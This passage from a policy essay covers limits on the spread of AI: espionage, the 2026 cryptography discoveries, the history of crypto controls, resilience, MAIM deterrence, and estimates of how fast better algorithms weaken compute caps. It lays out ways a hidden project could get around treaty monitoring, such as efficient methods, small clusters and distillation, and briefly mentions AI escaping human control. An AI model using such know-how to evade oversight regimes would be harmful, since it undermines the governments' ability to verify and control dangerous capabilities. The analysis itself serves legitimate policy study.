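All of these moves were between American companies, so they are only indirect evidence about what reaches China. But they mean that more companies hold each secret, and a foreign intelligence service needs to get into only one of them. Strict security could reduce how often staff change companies, but it might also drive some people away. Axios reports that top researchers value influence over what they build and the freedom to choose their own approach. A company that kept its teams from sharing their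 work with each other and restricted their travel would have trouble offering either.

### Independent discovery

Even perfect security would not stop a rival from having the same idea. Shlegeris mentions that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, before Google's DeepMind published them in 2022. All three companies were running similar experiments on similar models, so it isn't surprising that they reached similar answers.

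A more recent case comes from cryptography, the mathematics of codes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also noted that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research.

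The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, this would be a clear example of two companies making the same discovery. Even if they had not, they reached secret and sensitive results in the same field within months of each other, with comparable models. They are not entirely independent, because they hire from the same small group of people and know each other's published work. But a Chinese company with a similarly capable model could presumably use it in the same way, without stealing anything.

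The case also gives some support to secrecy. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies and the government had been discussing the work since the summer, and that it stayed secret for months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that rumours circulated before the announcement. He thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of a computer scientist's predictions, so it may not have involved a leak. The announcement helps rivals a little, since they now know there is something to find.

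A few months of secrecy can be very valuable here because people can switch to the newer standards that the US government recommends, which use different mathematics. The two companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. Once everyone has switched, it will matter much less who knows the attack. There is no such remedy for a better training method, so keeping it secret only delays others from getting it, unless governments use the time to prepare.

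The US government wanted more than secrecy. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, and two other agencies had announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this kind of work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions, citing two people familiar with the matter. The possible rules include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reported that the agency might also get a first look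 at the findings.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, opposed slowing research of this kind. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she argued that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery but should keep looking for more (Goldwasser, 2026). Codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and she thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that large companies and independent experts also thought controls on the research would harm national security.

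### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

Intelligence agencies have failed to keep cryptography to themselves before. In the early 1970s, researchers at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. One of them, Clifford Cocks, worked out a practical version in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. But the American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the basic idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially the same practical version in 1977, about four years after Cocks.

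The NSA disliked civilians working on encryption, which American export law treated as a munition. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its members might break that law by presenting their work at international meetings. The next year the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an invention secret. After protests, it withdrew the order within about two months. In the early 1980s the agency and some academics agreed on a voluntary system for researchers to send papers to the NSA before publication.

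By the 1990s banks, software companies and internet shops wanted strong encryption. The US government still limited encryption exports, so many companies sold weaker versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread around the world. Supporters printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts to mock the rules. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip for phones and computers that would encrypt messages strongly but let the authorities read them with a court order. It dropped the plan in 1996 after a backlash from companies, scientists and civil liberties groups.

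The courts then made the controls harder to defend. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department told him he would need an arms exporter's licence. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the constitution. In 2000 an appeals court agreed in a separate case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach the subject to foreign students. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list by the end of 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

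The controls had more effect on products than on ideas. They kept strong encryption out of some exported software for years, but students everywhere could read how it worked. AI companies might be easier to control than the cryptographers were. Most of the cryptographers worked at universities and wanted to publish, while AI companies already have commercial reasons for secrecy. But the companies also have far more money at stake, and would probably resist any rule that slowed them more than it slowed their competitors.

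### What export rules cover

The general US export regulations still reflect the difficulty of controlling public knowledge. They exempt technology and most software that the owner has published, as well as basic research that scientists intend to publish. An engineer can therefore post a training method online, where people in China can read it, without an export licence.

Unpublished know-how can fall under the regulations. If it is controlled, explaining it to a foreign national counts as an export even when both people are in the United States. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient and the intended use. Oddly, a company could need a licence to explain a controlled method to one foreign colleague but not to publish it for everyone.

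In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule did not cover open-weight models or restrict training methods in the same way. In May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Weights are easier to license than methods because officials can identify a file of weights by the compute used to train the model, whereas they would need a description of a method before deciding whether to control it.

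A single enforcement failure also matters more for know-how than for goods. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025), a student essay on missile technology, points out that know-how has to be transferred only once. A country that learns a method keeps it, whereas one that smuggles in chips needs more as the old ones wear out or become obsolete, which gives customs officers many chances to catch it.

### What secrecy hides from other governments

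Secrecy could help an agreement on chips by keeping efficient methods away from people with small, undeclared data centres. But it would also hide how much algorithms have improved, which governments need to know to lower a compute threshold sensibly. Suppose they set the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP based on published methods, and one company has a secret method that is ten times as efficient. That company could stay within the limit and build a system that would take everyone else 10²⁷ FLOP. Its rivals would not know that the limit was too high, and the company would have no reason to tell them.

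Secrecy can also alarm a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A government today might draw a similar conclusion if a competitor's best AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to guarded sites. It would struggle to tell whether they had stopped their research, as a treaty might require, or were continuing it in secret.

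The secret request to pause cryptography research has the same problem. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied, although Constantin, citing Reuters, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused. The Chinese government has even less reason to be sure that they all did, and it might also suspect that the NSA wanted to see new attacks first so that it could use them. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". Such a system may make American AI safer, but other governments cannot check it.

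A company at the top levels of the RAND framework would be closed to inspectors as well as spies. The resident auditors and interviews in MIRI's draft treaty would expose the people and code that the compartments protect. An inspector with access to every compartment would know more than almost any employee, which would make them an obvious target for recruitment by spies. Governments could perhaps give each other a figure for how efficient their methods were without explaining how the methods worked, but a suspicious rival would want to check it.

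## The view that ideas will spread and governments should prepare or deter

Limits on chips, bans on research and strict secrecy might slow the spread of dangerous AI abilities, but better methods could eventually get around each of them. Some researchers therefore plan for a world in which the methods have spread. Some of them want governments to prepare by building defences before an ability becomes common. Others want governments to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. Governments could start either policy without a treaty, and neither requires anyone to declare an algorithm.

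### Who gets a new ability first

The argument for preparation starts from who can afford what, and when. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express a model's performance p in terms of the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ converts money into computer operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Either improvement lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well.

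They give the example of training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A student with $5 could therefore match in 2021 what had cost a company $1,000 four years earlier. But if the company spent another $1,000 in 2021, it got as much training as $200,000 would have bought in 2017, so it could train a better program than the student could.

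If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, the largest developers will usually encounter them first. A medium-sized company will be able to reproduce them later, and an individual later still. Governments could use that time to find out what the leaders have discovered and prepare for when everyone else has it. Leading companies could help by using their stronger models to find and fix software weaknesses before others can exploit them.

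In practice the leaders' advantage may be larger than this, because they keep some methods secret and spend more each year. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic reported matching GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, but OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4.

The pattern has exceptions. A program that already labels 93% of photographs correctly can improve by only seven percentage points, so others catch up with the leaders. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring. A small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous tool with that little compute. If a leading developer publishes its model weights, everyone gets the ability at once, and governments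 have no interval in which to prepare.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she separates two aims that people often confuse. A government that wants to track the most advanced AI can concentrate on the few developers with enormous data centres. But stopping everyone from getting a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, means watching more people every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil made anyone with enough land a suspect.

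Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by having developers delay releasing the weights of new models, and by improving forecasts so that governments can start preparing sooner. Companies already test how much their models help people with steps towards making a biological weapon. In early 2025 she thought the results gave enough warning to start work on defences against novices making known pathogens. Her suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, developing broader vaccines and training the operators of critical infrastructure. She offers these as illustrations because she is not an expert in biology or computer security.

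### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, and to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

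They consider nonproliferation impractical because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. They also think it creates new dangers. If most of the economy relied on a few approved models, attackers could exploit the same flaw everywhere, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that one breakthrough in cheap training could overwhelm a government that had relied on restrictions and neglected its defences.

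Many of the defences they recommend have little to do with AI. A terrorist with expert advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. This resembles the IAEA's approach, except that governments would guard the ingredients of the attack rather than those of the AI system.

For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that for years have found software bugs faster than any person. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more from the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were difficult, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping websites.

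Kapoor and Narayanan consider efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Two months later, the company announced a model of the same class for general use in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If those safeguards hold, defenders have more than two months to prepare before attackers can use these capabilities. But Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, which is very little time for a hospital or a small town to replace old computer systems.

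Governments have also done little to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest this is because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. This is a weakness in their proposal, because a short buffer helps only a government that can act quickly.

### When one attack is enough

Preparation works best when defenders can fix a problem before attackers exploit it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography may be such a case, because users can move to newer standards. Other technologies may favour the attacker. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the spread of cryptography turned out well because it mainly protects people, and that the same spread would have been a disaster if cheap computers had made codes easier to break.

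The essay applies this to biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars trying to produce anthrax, but grew a vaccine strain that is harmless to people. An AI system with expert knowledge might help a group avoid such mistakes. The essay cites an estimate that training a system to match human scientists would take 10³⁵ FLOP, and predicts that the cost will fall to a few million dollars by the end of the 2030s. The compute estimate now looks far too high for at least some sciences, because AI systems made the cryptographic discoveries with much less. The danger could therefore arrive sooner.

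In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Suppose one person in 100 million did. If defences independently stopped each of those 80 attempts with 95% probability, the chance of stopping them all would be under 2%. Even at 99% it would be about 45%. Vaccines and quarantine could still limit the damage, but defences that are good enough against ordinary crime may be wholly inadequate if a single success kills millions.

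Supporters of preparation answer this in different ways. Pilz and colleagues accept that some abilities may be too dangerous to let spread, and want governments to prepare restrictions, including moratoria on particular areas of research. They also warn that a long pause gets harder to enforce as more people can afford the forbidden work. Toner says of a world facing several such threats within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still prefers her approach because she expects a permanent clampdown to fail, but she does not think her approach would help much against AI systems that escape human control.

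Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism that uses AI. They are probably right about the type of defence, but this doesn't show how much is needed. Screening that catches a handful of skilled attackers could fail against thousands of newly capable ones. They regard uncontrollable superintelligence as speculative, and concede that some policies they favour, such as encouraging open models, would make superintelligence harder to contain.

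### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Vaccines and software patches would offer little protection against a government that used vastly superior AI to dominate other countries. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence for this case with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

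*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how a state would respond to a rival's AI project, starting with small, covert interference and moving up to overt cyberattacks or missile strikes if the project continued. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects easy to attack because they depend on fragile supply chains and on data centres too large and hot to bury easily.

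The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why that logic does not carry over to an AI race. In the nuclear case, a government strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If it is only 10% likely to succeed, the prize has to exceed 910. The prospect of retaliation therefore holds both sides back.

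In the paper's model of an AI race, D has no effect on a government's decision, because waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. MAIM is meant to restore a reason for restraint by making the dangerous project likely to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reject criticism that judges MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because it relies on acting first.

### What each side must be able to see

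For the threat to work, a government has to know where its rival's main projects are and how advanced they are. It also has to distinguish a data centre that is developing a superintelligence from one that is answering customers' questions. The rival must know what would trigger an attack and believe that the government would detect it.

David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that MAIM meets these conditions. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late and approaches gradually. A company can hand over slightly more of its research to AI each month without doing anything that clearly justifies an attack. METR had access to internal data when it estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, but a foreign government would not.

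Abecassis also finds the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Advances in algorithms are the hardest to detect. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on watching compute, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025, even though they had been following Chinese AI for years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

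Spies could look for the methods directly, but a spy who understands a rival's best training method has also stolen it. Arnold expects this to raise tensions, because the rival can't tell whether the spying is meant to keep the peace or to win the race. The rival would also have good reason to adopt the strict security that the RAND team recommends, which would make its progress even harder to follow. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so a country would struggle to follow both their advice and Aschenbrenner's.

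Sabotage is also less effective against an idea than against a building. If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips, but its researchers had a method that needed only 10% of the compute, the remaining chips could do the original work. The researchers would still know the method and could restart training from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulated crises he has taken part in, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

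### False alarms

A government could also attack by mistake. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

Such errors could be common even with good intelligence, because the event officials are looking for is rare. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive advance in five of every 100 assessments. If analysts catch 90% of the real cases and wrongly issue a warning in 10% of the others, they will produce 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones, so about two thirds of their warnings will be false.

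Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous if progress is fast, and each side knows that the other faces the same choice. Arnold fears that this would push both to strike early. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI will affect the risk of war more than how close anyone really is. He adds that China might not want to attack, since it could let American companies do the expensive work and then copy them.

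### The reply from MAIM's supporters

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous, but blame the race to superintelligence for that danger. They argue that governments will spy on each other and plan sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings and small first steps. A mistaken cyberattack on one data centre would leave more room to back down than a mistaken missile strike. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of false alarms if the side under attack also sees the first steps as a warning, but it doesn't help with a breakthrough that nobody notices.

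They say that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But vague threats are more convincing when both sides can see what has happened, and an efficient training method, unlike a blackout, could go unnoticed for months.

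Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who criticise the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether any country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Fearon is also sceptical, because he expects nuclear weapons to protect their owners even from a much more advanced rival, which could not be sure of destroying every weapon or intercepting every missile. If he is right, governments have less reason to risk a war over who is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence.

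Another way to prevent an attack is to reassure the potential attacker. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. The paper suggests that even a modest increase in their confidence might avert a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for one, would be reassured by American promises.

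Abecassis would keep the threat of force but move the red line to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Outsiders can see both, so they would make fewer mistakes about whether a country had crossed the line. Governments would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. They would also have to threaten smaller and smaller data centres as algorithms improved.

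## How fast better algorithms weaken a limit on computing

A limit on chips looks sensible if the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year, but almost pointless if it falls sixtyfold in a year. Published estimates span nearly that whole range, mainly because researchers measured different things.

### Measuring progress by prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so researchers often measure how good the predictions are. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If the probability was 50%, the score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. If it was 10%, the score is about 2.3. The average score over a long text is the model's loss, also known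 as log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used this measure on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Nobody had trained a model with 2012 methods on the scale of 2023, so they could not compare old and new methods directly. They started instead from an equation that predicts a model's loss L from its size and training data:

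L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like a larger model or more data, raising the effective values of N and D by a fixed percentage each every year. They chose the percentages that best fitted the 231 models. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If better methods doubled the effective values of both N and D every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every eight months.

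The study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The uncertainty range was about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The "threefold a year" figure in many proposals usually comes from this estimate.

The study is now mostly of historical interest. It stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Later training and prompting have since become much more important. Newer models also combined better methods with far more compute, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically.

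### Gains that appear only at large scale

At that pace, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient over the period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find where the gain had come from by running experiments called ablations. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

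Most of the components made less than a twofold difference, and their gains overlapped. Based on multiplying the separate results, a modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network, but the measured figure was 7.9. Multiplying the published savings of many small methods will therefore probably overestimate their combined effect. Even after including other researchers' figures for better data and two further improvements, Gundlach and colleagues reached only about 76, and 22,000 is nearly 300 times as large.

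They found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. (These figures, from a revised version of the paper, are slightly higher than the ones Epoch AI quoted.) By contrast, a transformer with older components improved with size at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the later refinements gave roughly the same advantage at every scale.

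One other change helped large runs more than small ones. Until 2022, the standard advice was to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model and relatively little on more training text. The Chinchilla scaling laws corrected this advice, which had wasted little compute in small experiments but wasted more as runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The total gain over an LSTM comes to

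352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 is the gain from the transformer, 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything else they counted. This is about 2.1-fold a year. It leaves a gap of about 6.5 times between their total and the earlier estimate, which they think better data or many small innovations might explain.

On this account, two discoveries produced most of the progress, and they became more valuable because developers kept buying more chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, explains why this makes the usual measure odd. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only made their training runs larger. The transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing, and the statistical method would have recorded steady algorithmic progress although nobody had improved an algorithm. The measured rate can also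 depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models whose efficiency grows 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

The largest transformer in the experiments was tiny, with 29 million adjustable values, and the factor of 352 depends on extending a trend far beyond the range tested. Researchers have also spent much less effort on tuning large LSTMs than on tuning large transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

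### Why this helps inspectors, and how much

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an agreement to monitor large training runs would be more effective, because new methods would help most in the places inspectors already visit and much less on a small hidden cluster. The paper estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency by only about a factor of 20, less than hardware improved over the same time. A cap on compute would also stop existing methods from becoming more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers may need large runs to recognise a good method.

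However, the slowdown could be modest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that companies probably compare each new model with last year's methods, not with LSTMs. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the company records a 3.3-fold gain. With only 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain from the 2026 methods might have been 2.5-fold.

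Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, but the same arithmetic applies to a treaty that caps compute. The 2.5-fold figure applies here because nobody under the cap could train on a larger scale. The compute needed for an ability falls a hundredfold in five years at 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.8 years at 3.3-fold, so in this example the cap gains negotiators a little over a year.

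A method like the transformer saves the most compute on hard targets. In the experiments, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed for the easy target eightfold and for the hard target 29-fold. The abilities that worry negotiators are presumably among the hardest to reach, so if someone discovered a similar successor to the transformer, a treaty might suddenly lose much of its safety margin after several years of little change. The experiments are therefore more reassuring about small groups using known methods than about the next major discovery.

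Better data may also help small projects more than large ones. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data was worth 12 times as much compute and the newest recipe 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that clean data matters less to a large model, which has enough capacity to absorb a lot of junk. If so, a hidden project with few chips could gain a lot from datasets that anyone can download.

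Estimates based on cost can also be misleading under a treaty that counts FLOP. The February essay discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to getting more work out of the same chips, 5 to better learning methods and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40, or about 1.7-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess, and its author admits to having no experience of training such models. The savings from cheaper hardware and better use of chips still matter to inspectors because they make a hidden cluster cheaper to build.

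### Catching up with a known model

The estimate that most alarms supporters of a compute threshold came from MIRI in December 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how little compute later developers need to reach a capability level that someone else reached first. This catch-up progress includes improvements made after pretraining, and later developers can also learn from the earlier model.

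Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of ten tests into a single score, and Epoch AI estimates how much compute went into training each model. The MIRI researcher chose a series of scores, such as 20, 25 and 30, and looked for the models that had reached each score with less compute than any before them. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. Most of the data came from 2023 to 2025.

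The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data fell about 60-fold. As a check, the researcher compared two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second came out seven and a half months after the first and did better on the tests, despite using about a tenth of the compute for training.

The researcher's forecast for the following year was lower, at about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. This wide range is reasonable because the lines for individual scores fell anywhere from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic suspected that a few models with wastefully large training runs had made the starting points too high. Removing two of these models lowered the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

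Other objections are harder to answer by dropping models. Companies increasingly tune their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Either can raise a later model's score without improving its other abilities as much. Many of the later models also reason at length before they answer, so they need less compute in training partly because they use more when answering. The critic who raised these points still thought that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and expected the compute needed to reach one high score to fall about 13-fold within a year.

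Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a lower figure with a different method. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and used this equation:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of its methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation came in several sizes built with the same recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central estimates, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a sixfold fall. The result depends heavily on k. Using only the second generation to estimate it gives a fourfold fall, and using only the third gives a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from a factor of 1 (no fall) to 50.

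They also left out models they knew were distilled from other models. MIRI's researcher kept these in, because real developers can learn from existing models. Both choices are defensible, and the right one for a treaty depends on which ability the treaty is meant to contain. If a model with that ability is already on sale or free to download, a rival can distil it, and the faster rates are more realistic. If nobody has built such a model yet, a hidden project has nothing to distil and would have to rely on the slower kind of progress. A treaty that stopped the leaders early would therefore probably stay effective longer than one signed after companies had released a dangerous model.

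### The sharp fall in loss in 2026

All of these estimates describe methods from 2025 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022. OpenAI measured the loss on part of its own code that it had kept out of training.

In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures, with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

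Algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips or data. OpenAI's chart plots loss only against dates. Raschka wanted to see the same figures plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from efficiency.

The jump may also reflect delayed work. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have solved its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used idle computing capacity within a few months. If the steeper trend lasted from February to November, METR's two lines imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year since late 2022, roughly double the earlier pace. If gw is right,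 that average may be a better guide than the sevenfold figure.

The measurements could be misleading too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have adjusted the scores for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a fairly small amount of code.

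The 2026 figures are good evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weaker evidence about how fast a compute threshold would become less effective. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects that AI may help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, estimates from earlier years will probably be too low.

### What loss leaves out

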